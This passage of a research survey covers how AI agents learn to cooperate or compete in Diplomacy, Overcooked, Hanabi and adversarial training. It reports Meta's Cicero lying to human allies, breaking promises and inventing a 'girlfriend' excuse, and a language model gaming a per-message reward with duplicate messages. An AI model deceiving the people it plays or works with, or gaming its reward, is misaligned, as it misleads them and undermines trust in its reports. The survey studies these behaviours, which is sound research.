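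Even this test could not detect an equal dislike of all six rivals, because such a dislike doesn't affect choices while the total is fixed. Detecting it would require changing the scoring so that, for example, a support order gave another player extra points without taking them from anyone. An agent that understood the new rule and gave up a few of its own points to prevent the bonus would be showing spite, while one that ignored the bonus might only be indifferent.

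These experiments also tested agents in the same game they had trained on, so they do not show how zero-sum training affects play in a different game. The two-player version could be used to test this, because it has the same map and orders but helping the other player never benefits a player. Researchers could take an agent trained as France and Austria, train it further on the seven-player game, and compare its effective support with that of an agent trained only on the seven-player game. If the first agent supported others less even after it had learned to play equally well, that would be evidence of a lasting habit from two-player competition.

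## Diplomacy with negotiation

In the standard version of Diplomacy, players hold private conversations before each turn. They can promise anything, and the rules don't oblige them to keep their promises. An agent rewarded only for its own score can therefore lie to its allies as well as attack them.

An agent can break a promise out of self-interest, so a broken promise alone is not a sign of spite. For example, a selfish agent (λ = 0) that expects a score of 20 per cent if it keeps a promise and 25 per cent if it breaks it will break it, regardless of how much this hurts its partner.

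### How Cicero plans and negotiates

Cicero, built at Meta, was the first agent to play Diplomacy with negotiation at a human level. It has two main parts, a planner that picks the orders and a language model that writes the messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

Before each turn, Cicero predicts what the other six players will do. A network trained on human games first predicts their moves from the board and the conversation so far. Cicero then corrects this prediction with a version of piKL, which assumes that players want a high score but stay fairly close to human habits. Cicero does not separately judge whether a message is a lie. If a player promises to retreat, the first prediction gives a retreat a higher probability, and the correction lowers it again if breaking the promise would benefit the player.

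In one position, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85 per cent probability that England would retreat, and pulled back its own fleet. When England refused, Cicero predicted an attack and attacked first with the fleet. When England agreed on condition that France also move two armies away from the coast, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left the armies where they were.

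To choose its own orders, Cicero looks for the set a with the highest value of

u(a) + w·log τ(a).

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score, τ(a) is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation, and w is 0.003. Suppose people who have made a certain promise are nine times as likely to keep it as to give one particular set of orders that breaks it. The second term then gives keeping the promise an advantage of 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.007. If scores run from 0 to 1, Cicero breaks the promise whenever this raises its expected score by more than about 0.7 percentage points, so promises had only a weak effect on its orders.

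The planner also controls the messages. Each message starts from an intent, which is a list of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's own orders in the intent are the ones it currently plans to give. It chooses the other player's orders from those that would benefit that player or that the player already seems likely to give, picking whichever would help Cicero most. The language model then writes a message that fits the intent, such as a request for support.

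To teach the language model this link, Bakhtin and colleagues labelled nearly 13 million messages from human games with the orders that each one implied. People lie and change their minds, so the orders players later gave don't always match their messages. The researchers therefore trained another network to infer the implied orders, using only cases where the players seemed to have been truthful. Experts judged 93 per cent of the trained model's messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

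Finally, filters remove nonsense, messages that contradict the intent, and messages that would make Cicero's plan less effective. The last filter helps stop Cicero from warning a player it is about to attack. Cicero can therefore mislead by leaving things out, even if everything it writes matches its plan.

### Human data and the online league

DORA's results had already shown that an agent trained only by self-play can do badly with people. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that even unlimited computing power would not guarantee that such an agent plays well with people, and that agents that learn to talk by self-play can develop a language nobody else understands. They therefore trained Cicero's language model on human messages and penalized departures from human play during self-play.

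Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. The website told users that the site had taken part in AI research, but nobody told the players that Cicero was in their game. Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. An equal split among the seven players in a game would give each 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament within the league.

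No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognized Cicero as an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

### Whether Cicero deceived its allies

Cicero's makers described it as "largely honest and helpful", but Park, Goldstein and colleagues read transcripts of its games and called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023).

In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, explaining afterwards that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

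Meta's researchers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie" to mislead opponents. They added that the best players rarely lie, because lying destroys trust. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, similarly says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Cicero's messages were set, for strategic reasons, to match its plans.

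Much of this disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. Cicero could meet its makers' standard and still count as deceptive under this definition. It recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise could match the plan when Cicero wrote it and conflict with it minutes later. That might explain the attack on Russia.

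It doesn't explain the promise to England, which Cicero made after arranging the attack with Germany. The planner may never have controlled that promise. An intent lists orders for Cicero and the recipient, so it can't represent a commitment to defend someone if a third player attacks. The language model may have generated the promise because people often write similar ones. The filter for messages that contradict the intent also caught only 65 per cent of them in a test. The girlfriend story is probably imitation too, since the planner handles only orders.

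If this is right, Cicero attacked England to improve its own score and lied because it was imitating people. The planner did not account for how a betrayal would affect Cicero's later relationships, so it had no incentive to protect Cicero's reputation. Cicero's honesty came from the link its makers designed between intents and messages, not from its reward for winning.

### How often Cicero broke its word

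Park and colleagues chose striking examples, which can't show how often Cicero misled people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games, with people in 69 of the player slots and copies of Cicero in the other 99. The human players knew that an AI was taking part.

Before negotiating, people entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies. The researchers took Cicero's planned orders from its intents. A program then translated the messages into orders so the researchers could compare what players wrote with what they did.

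A sender broke a commitment by promising an order and not giving it. A sender persuaded a recipient by suggesting an order that the recipient had not planned but then gave.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

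By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than people did. But only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten real ones. It also checked only specific orders, so it couldn't detect a false offer of an alliance. It would probably have missed the promise to defend England too, so the low rates don't refute the examples in Park and colleagues.

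People nevertheless marked more of Cicero's messages as lies, 14.4 per cent compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of lying, because people were bad at spotting lies. Of the 45 lies that people admitted telling other people, the recipients caught five.

People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their 5,151 messages to it as lies (5.3 per cent), compared with 45 of 2,276 messages to other people (2.0 per cent). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people believed Cicero would not hold a grudge.

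### Winning without persuading

Cicero won 20 of these 24 games, although people were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Some of that gap may come from players distrusting Cicero, since they became fairly good at working out which powers it was playing.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero to find out how much its messages helped. In each game, four copies played in silence and three could communicate. Depending on the game, these three sent normal messages, only the parts of messages about orders, or random messages from old games. The best form of communication yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more.

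Cicero therefore seems to have won mainly through better planning. However, the experiment had no human players. Humans might refuse to work with someone who sent random messages, so negotiation could have mattered more in the league. Still, Cicero's scores alone are weak evidence that it cooperated well.

### Agreements, betrayal and punishment

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied agents that do hold grudges. They started with networks that had learned Diplomacy without messages, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They froze these networks and added two simple protocols for making agreements without natural language. One let two players agree not to attack each other for a turn, and the other let them agree on the exact orders both would give.

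The agents look for agreements by simulating the next turn with and without each possible deal. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains. For example, a deal that raises each player's chance of winning by 2 percentage points (2 × 2 = 4) beats one that raises one player's chance by 3 points and the other's by 1 (3 × 1 = 3).

When agreements were binding, agents that negotiated agreements on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. Agents that negotiated agreements not to attack won at most 1.56 times as often.

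Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated type assumed that its partner would keep the deal and chose the most profitable orders, even if those orders broke the deal. It won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

The researchers tried two defences. Some agents made no further deals with a player that had cheated them. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, spent the rest of the game maximizing

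V_i − αV_j,

where V_i is the agent's own chance of winning and V_j is the cheat's. With α = 1, the value used in the experiments, this amounts to a social weight of −1 towards one rival. Suppose one set of orders gives the agent a 20 per cent chance of winning and the cheat 15 per cent, while another gives them 16 and 5. A selfish agent chooses the first. A Sanctioning Agent chooses the second, because 16 − 5 is more than 20 − 15.

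When most players were Sanctioning Agents, they won more often than the cheats. The researchers then tuned a cheat to play against six Sanctioning Agents. It learned to wait until cheating would bring a large gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7 per cent of its agreements and won only 1.0 to 1.7 per cent more often than its opponents.

A Sanctioning Agent may give up 4 percentage points to take 10 from a rival, but only if that rival has cheated it, and the prospect of retaliation deters cheating. The retaliation would look spiteful to anyone who saw only that turn. Macé and colleagues similarly argue that spite can be advantageous as a commitment. Once a player has cheated, the agent keeps trying to lower that player's chances even when this will no longer deter anyone.

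The researchers wrote the formula that made these agents vengeful, so the agents did not learn vengeance themselves. The loyal, cheating and vengeful agents all used the same frozen networks, so their differences came entirely from the added rules. The results also don't show whether agents would keep punishing cheats if they continued to learn. Punishing a cheat puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so agents may do better if they leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games with the same opponents might help sustain punishment.

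### Language models that play Diplomacy

Newer work often uses general-purpose language models, some trained on Diplomacy and others only prompted to play it. A model that is only prompted plays with the dispositions it already had, so its play is not evidence about the effects of competitive training. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier findings that a prompt can change a model's negotiating style from cooperative to adversarial without retraining.

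*SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested prompted models and found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model and a strong planner, controlled far fewer supply centres when players could exchange messages. The models' messages almost always matched their stated aims and mostly proposed deals that helped both sides. But after a betrayal, the models often kept to simple patterns instead of adapting. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game without special training.

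*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose Diplomacy orders in small steps. Training moved the model's openings as England closer to equilibrium play, and in one case study the model used a feint to attack where its opponent was weak. In a test of how much two parts of the method contributed, the model played against six copies of DipNet. DipNet can't negotiate, so those games tested only the model's orders.

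In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy with messages. The model gained 1 point of reward for each supply centre it captured and lost 1 for each it gave up. It also earned a small bonus for having more centres than at the start, and 0.02 for each message in the main phase of a turn. The reward did not depend directly on how other players did.

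They then looked for behaviours that changed between early and late training. The model increasingly wrote like Napoleon, with royal titles, and seemed to focus more on opposing Germany, which may have been good strategy. They also examined whether training had changed how often the model proposed pacts to powers it was secretly planning to attack. Giving another language model a description of this possible change didn't significantly help it tell early play from late play.

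The model learned to send duplicate messages, each of which earned the bonus, and also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. This is a small example of a rewarded behaviour carrying over to a similar, unrewarded one, but it has little to do with how the model treats others. The evidence comes from a single successful training run, and Yan and colleagues did not test the model outside Diplomacy.

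In a separate experiment, they gave an untrained Qwen3 model a prompt describing ten behaviours they had found, including building coalitions and returning favours. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The experiment can't show which behaviours helped, because it had ten games in each condition and put all ten behaviours in one prompt. But it suggests that a selfish player can gain from instructions that include cooperation.

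### Welfare Diplomacy

A game in which everyone can gain would better test whether dispositions learned in Diplomacy carry over. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) creates one by changing the scoring. Each winter, a player receives welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game has no victory by conquest. It ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximize its own total points.

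A power with five centres earns nothing in a year when it has five units, but earns 4 points if it keeps only one. Two neighbours that both disarm can therefore both gain, but one that disarms alone may lose its centres. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the game with at least six players, disarming together can be a Nash equilibrium if the others would retaliate against an attacker. Disarming earlier earns everyone more points, but it requires the players to coordinate their retaliation.

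They tested the full game with prompted language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When copies of the same model played together, GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare, while many other models did no better than players who moved at random. The models also took far fewer centres from each other than in ordinary Diplomacy. The experimenters had not trained them on either game, so the difference came from the rules and instructions.

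GPT-4's cooperation was easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that began by playing like the other GPT-4 agents. Once the others had mostly disarmed, or after three years, it switched to a network that Anthony and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary Diplomacy without messages. After capturing more than ten centres, or with two years left, it switched back and disarmed to collect welfare points. A single exploiter could earn more this way than by cooperating. The other agents kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it started attacking.

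This is the closest that Mukobi and colleagues came to testing an agent trained on ordinary Diplomacy. It shows that the network's skill at conquest helped in the new game. It is not evidence that the network had a disposition to attack, because the experimenters decided when to switch the network on, and it had never learned to value welfare points. Later papers used the game for other purposes. *DSGBench* (2025) compares prompted models, and *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) studies translation between agents.

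Researchers could test this properly with a language model like the one that Yan and colleagues trained, because it can read the new rules. They would compare its play in Welfare Diplomacy with that of the same model before training and of a copy trained for equally long on a cooperative game. The Diplomacy-trained model might keep more units only as a defence against expected attacks, or seize more centres only to gain points, so neither behaviour would establish spite. To test for spite, the researchers could let each player give up one welfare point to remove five from a player that had never attacked it.

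## Overcooked and Hanabi: playing with unfamiliar partners

DORA's failures with unfamiliar Diplomacy players seemed to come from clashing conventions, but DORA had also trained by taking territory from rivals. In Overcooked and Hanabi, all players receive the same payoff, so an agent's failure with new partners comes from self-play rather than zero-sum training.

Overcooked is a video game about chefs who share a kitchen. Researchers use a simplified version in which two chefs move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The chefs can block each other, so they have to coordinate their movements as well as divide the work.

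In Hanabi, players try to lay down cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint token to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and regains one each time a player discards. The game ends early if the team plays three wrong cards. Because hints are scarce, good players infer more from them than the colour or number pointed out.

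Overcooked and Hanabi are standard tests of zero-shot coordination, in which agents that have not trained together must cooperate without time to adjust to each other. Their designers may agree on a training method beforehand. In ad hoc teamwork, a closely related problem, agents may learn about their partners as they play.

### Self-play agents with human partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used two small games to illustrate why self-play might prepare an agent to compete against people but not to cooperate with them. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the common-payoff game, the agent assumes its partner will play perfectly and aims for 8 points, but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

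They built the simplified Overcooked to test this, with five kitchens.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The chefs easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each chef is better placed for a different job |
| Coordination Ring | The chefs block each other unless they circulate in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | Neither chef can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round it |

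Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of three, where altered copies of the best agent replaced the worst. A third group trained with a human model, a network trained to imitate people. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained the human model on half of them. They trained a second model, the human proxy, on the other half and kept it for testing.

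The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even an agent that imitated people. The agents trained with the human model did far better. The proxy's mistakes can't explain the whole gap, because an agent trained with the proxy also scored much higher with it than the self-play agents did.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. These differences were smaller than with the proxy, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The analysis left out 41 games, in many of which people ignored the task and tested the agent, for example by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage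 over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant.

Some of the agents' failures looked inconsiderate. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population agents usually expected movement in only one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited for a person to serve the soup from it while the person was busy filling the other. The agents lost as many points as their partners through this behaviour, and practice with a human model reduced it without any change to the reward.

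Carroll and colleagues also considered whether practising with the human model helped only because the model acts more randomly than a trained agent and so exposes its partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely but suggested checking it by training one agent on many different kitchens.

### The lever game

Suppose two strangers must each pick one of ten levers without communicating. If they pick the same lever, they both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. The levers are otherwise identical.

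An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, because its copy always picks the same one. A second agent, trained separately, is equally likely to settle on any of the nine. The two agents therefore match one time in nine, for an average payoff of about 0.11. They could get 0.9 if both picked the remaining lever, but agents don't learn to pick it in self-play because it pays less than 1.

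Hu, Lerer and colleagues use this game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* to introduce a change to self-play. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected shared score when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximizes the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. A symmetry is a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. The agent therefore practises with partners that play as it does but may have made every arbitrary choice differently.

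In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine levers that pay 1. They leave the 0.9 lever alone, since no other lever pays the same. If an agent picks the 0.9 lever with probability q, its average score with a relabelled partner is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

The first term covers the cases where both players pick the 0.9 lever. The second covers the cases where both pick a lever worth 1, and their choices match one time in nine. The total is 0.11 at q = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at q = 1, so Other-Play picks the 0.9 lever every time.

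Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better than by using it too. The proof assumes that labels have no shared meaning. Two people facing a row of levers might both pick the first one and earn 1 each, but Other-Play is designed to ignore clues such as a lever's position.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which set the game up as a benchmark, had already found that learning agents trained by self-play scored barely above zero when paired with agents from separate training runs.

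Renaming the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game, so Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random renaming of the colours in every training game. They added this to SAD, a strong self-play method, with and without an extra task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. They trained 12 agents, with different random starting points and network designs, for each of the four combinations of with or without renaming and with or without the extra task.

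| Training method | Score with itself | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when agents play only with copies of themselves. SAD's low cross-play score comes from pairing agents trained with the same reward and method. One SAD agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

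The extra task helped more than Other-Play did on its own, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about their cards. Other-Play also leaves some conventions in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't affect that rule.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best agent trained with both additions and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. For comparison, pairs of people on an online Hanabi site average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

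Designers have to specify the symmetries for Other-Play, which is easy for card colours but difficult in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them, including some that go beyond relabelling. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) instead trained a series of agents without using symmetries, with each level learning to play with the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time. Hanabi has since been used to test language models too, as in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

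### What people thought of the Other-Play agent

A good score does not guarantee that people like their partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people each played three games with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules. The players didn't know which was which.

People's scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, and judged it the better Hanabi player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent and still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

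Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. A plausible reason is that experienced players expect hints to have their usual meanings, and SmartBot's rules include common human conventions. The Other-Play agent had learned to play with partners trained to play with strangers, whereas people often agree on conventions before a game. One player complained about giving the agent information that "he just throws away".

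People did like some learned agents in a larger experiment with 241 participants. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that three agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings. The first-level agent acts only on information from the game itself and infers nothing from its partner's behaviour. Agents at higher levels assume that their partner plays like the level below.

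The Other-Play agent again received low ratings, even though it had the best average score with unrelated AI partners (16.4 points). How well an agent scores with other AI systems is therefore an imperfect guide to how people will feel about it. People's scores with an agent also correlated only weakly with their ratings of it (0.20, after the researchers excluded a bot that moved at random).

Participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable. Of the presses after an agent played a card, 43 per cent were about cards the agent should have known were unplayable. A person could mistake such a move for sabotage, although it hurts the agent's own score just as much.

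### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play, which varies the partners themselves rather than relabelling the game as Other-Play does.

1. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, changing only the random starting point. They kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
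2. They froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn from this pool.

The different starting points produce different conventions, such as which way to walk around a ring, and the three versions differ in skill. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

To measure the effect of the less skilled partners, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the fully trained partners. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with partners that neither agent had trained with.

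| Partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The smaller pool still contained 32 independently trained partners, so practice with many conventions was not enough. The agent also had to learn what to do when a partner is slow or makes mistakes. Private conventions are therefore only part of the reason self-play agents have trouble playing with people.

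In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human model. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, though only narrowly to the agent trained with a human model (p = 0.047). A lack of data may have weakened that agent, since Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of this data for the proxy.

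The agent's movements help explain the result. It used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving in four of the five kitchens, which suggests it got stuck behind people less often. One participant said some partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

The population agents did worse even though 32 of them had trained together. In a common-payoff game, agents that train together all benefit from playing alike, so their play tends to become less varied. The agents in DeepMind's Capture the Flag population also faced each other as opponents, which may have kept their play more varied.

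A pool of training partners can still lack habits that real people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every agent in the pool learns to cook onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. The game is no longer common-payoff, because the agent's reward omits the person's preference. The agent interferes because it never trained with a partner who wanted tomato soup, though its behavior can look hostile. Later methods try to widen the pool. For example, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to be incompatible with each other.

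### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) ran a version of the check that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Agents trained only with copies of themselves, but in a different kitchen each time. The kitchens came from a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ designs.

They first tried the idea on a simple game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different green squares. With a fixed grid, self-play agents can learn a rule that red always goes up and blue always goes down, but an agent from another run may have learned the opposite. Such a rule is useless if the squares and starting positions keep changing, so the agents have to learn something more general.

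Agents trained on changing grids scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, higher than both self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained on that grid. A partner that always responded perfectly would score 0.955.

The results in Overcooked were similar. Jha and colleagues' agents never trained on the five original kitchens, but they had higher average cross-play scores there than agents trained specifically for those kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero. They had apparently learned sequences of movements for one kitchen rather than a general way to make soup.

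Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agents trained across kitchens scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did, but lower than E3T agents. E3T is a form of self-play that adds randomness to the partner's moves and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. The E3T agents had practised in the test kitchens. People nevertheless gave the cross-kitchen agents better ratings. These agents collided with people least often, which Jha and colleagues interpret as a sign that they follow a general norm of keeping out of the way. Giving way to a person who plays badly can lower the score, which may explain why the cross-kitchen agents scored lower than E3T agents despite their better ratings.

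Self-play with identical copies can produce a good partner if the situations vary enough, so the original failure may have come mainly from self-play in a single unchanging situation. That at least partly fits the explanation Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely.

However, training in varied kitchens does not remove conventions entirely. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a foraging game where two players have to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by cross-environment self-play did well when the goals moved, but their scores dropped when they played with an unfamiliar partner. They had still learned private conventions for choosing between the goals. In Overcooked, such agents also had incompatible conventions for which way to go round the Coordination Ring layout.

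Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They trained six agents by self-play across many kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with these saved versions as partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do. In the foraging game, it scored about twice as much as the cross-environment self-play agents when both the partner and the goal locations were new.

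In a study with 73 people, the new agent scored significantly higher than five others, including a Fictitious Co-Play agent and a cross-environment self-play agent. Participants rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating. The study did not include E3T, which had outscored cross-environment self-play in the earlier study, so it does not show whether the new agent or E3T scores higher with people.

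The agent's internal state contained information about how skilled its partner was, and the agent adjusted its behaviour accordingly. In one position in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but with a poorly trained partner it tended to go to the other pot, where its onion would complete a soup. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) similarly reports that, in a study with 119 people, teams scored higher with an adaptive agent than with either of two alternatives.

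### Evidence for conventions, but not about spite

Of the candidate explanations, these experiments best support private conventions. In Hanabi, randomly renaming the colours greatly raised cross-play scores without changing the reward. The rest of the difficulty with unfamiliar partners seems to come from limited experience, since agents also improved when they practised with unskilled partners or in unfamiliar kitchens.

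To find out whether competition makes these problems worse in team games, researchers would need to compare an agent trained in a team contest with one trained equally narrowly on a common-payoff game.

Spite is a different matter, because common-payoff games hide it just as zero-sum games do. When both players receive X, an agent with social weight λ maximizes

X + λX = (1 + λ)X.

Every agent with λ above −1 therefore prefers the same policies. In another game, an agent with λ = −0.5 would give up one point to lower a stranger's score by three. In Overcooked, it can't lower its partner's score without lowering its own, so it will cook soup as diligently as an agent with positive λ. Zero-sum games rule out only weights of 1 or more, so an agent could train on both chess and Overcooked, play both perfectly, and still have any social weight between −1 and 1.

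## Adversarial training in the style of GANs

An agent that trains only on Overcooked is never rewarded for hurting its partner, but some training methods reward one network for another's failure, even when the second network is supposed to learn to cooperate. The best-known similar method is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces artificial images and other data.

### How a GAN works

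A GAN consists of two networks that train together. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator looks at both real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each one is real. If D(x) is its estimate for a sample x, and G(z) is what the generator makes from noise z, the networks compete over

V = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated samples.

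The discriminator learns to raise V and the generator learns to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. In the ideal case, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the generated samples have the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator outputs one half for every sample. Real networks do not meet the conditions for the minimax theorem. Training can cycle, or the generator can end up producing only a few kinds of sample.

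In practice, the generator is usually trained to maximize log d rather than minimize log(1 − d), where d is the probability the discriminator gives a generated picture of being real. This makes the generator learn much faster when d is small. The discriminator computes d from a raw score, and as that score rises, log(1 − d) falls at a rate of d, while log d rises at a rate of 1 − d. If d = 0.01, these rates are 0.01 and 0.99.

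The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that this version of the game is no longer zero-sum. For a single generated sample, the two payoffs, log d and log(1 − d), add up to −1.39 when d is 0.5 and −4.62 when d is 0.01. One network still gains when d rises and the other when it falls, but their total payoff now changes with d. The original GAN paper analysed the zero-sum version, but its published experiments used the altered one, according to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017).

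GANs can't show whether dispositions carry over. After training, people use the generator to make samples and usually discard the discriminator. Neither network then interacts with another agent whose payoff it could affect, so we couldn't observe a social weight even if the network had learned one.

### Adversaries that set impossible tasks

In reinforcement learning, an adversary can design the tasks a learner practises on. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), a network built mazes by placing the learner, the goal and obstacles on a grid.

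The simplest way to reward such an adversary is to give it the negative of the learner's score. The adversary then does best by walling off the goal, so the learner scores 0 whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. This training aims for a maximin policy, but if one possible maze gives every policy 0, all policies have the same worst case and are equally good by the maximin criterion.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds a second learner, called the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes. The adversary and the antagonist are both rewarded for

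regret = antagonist's score − learner's score,

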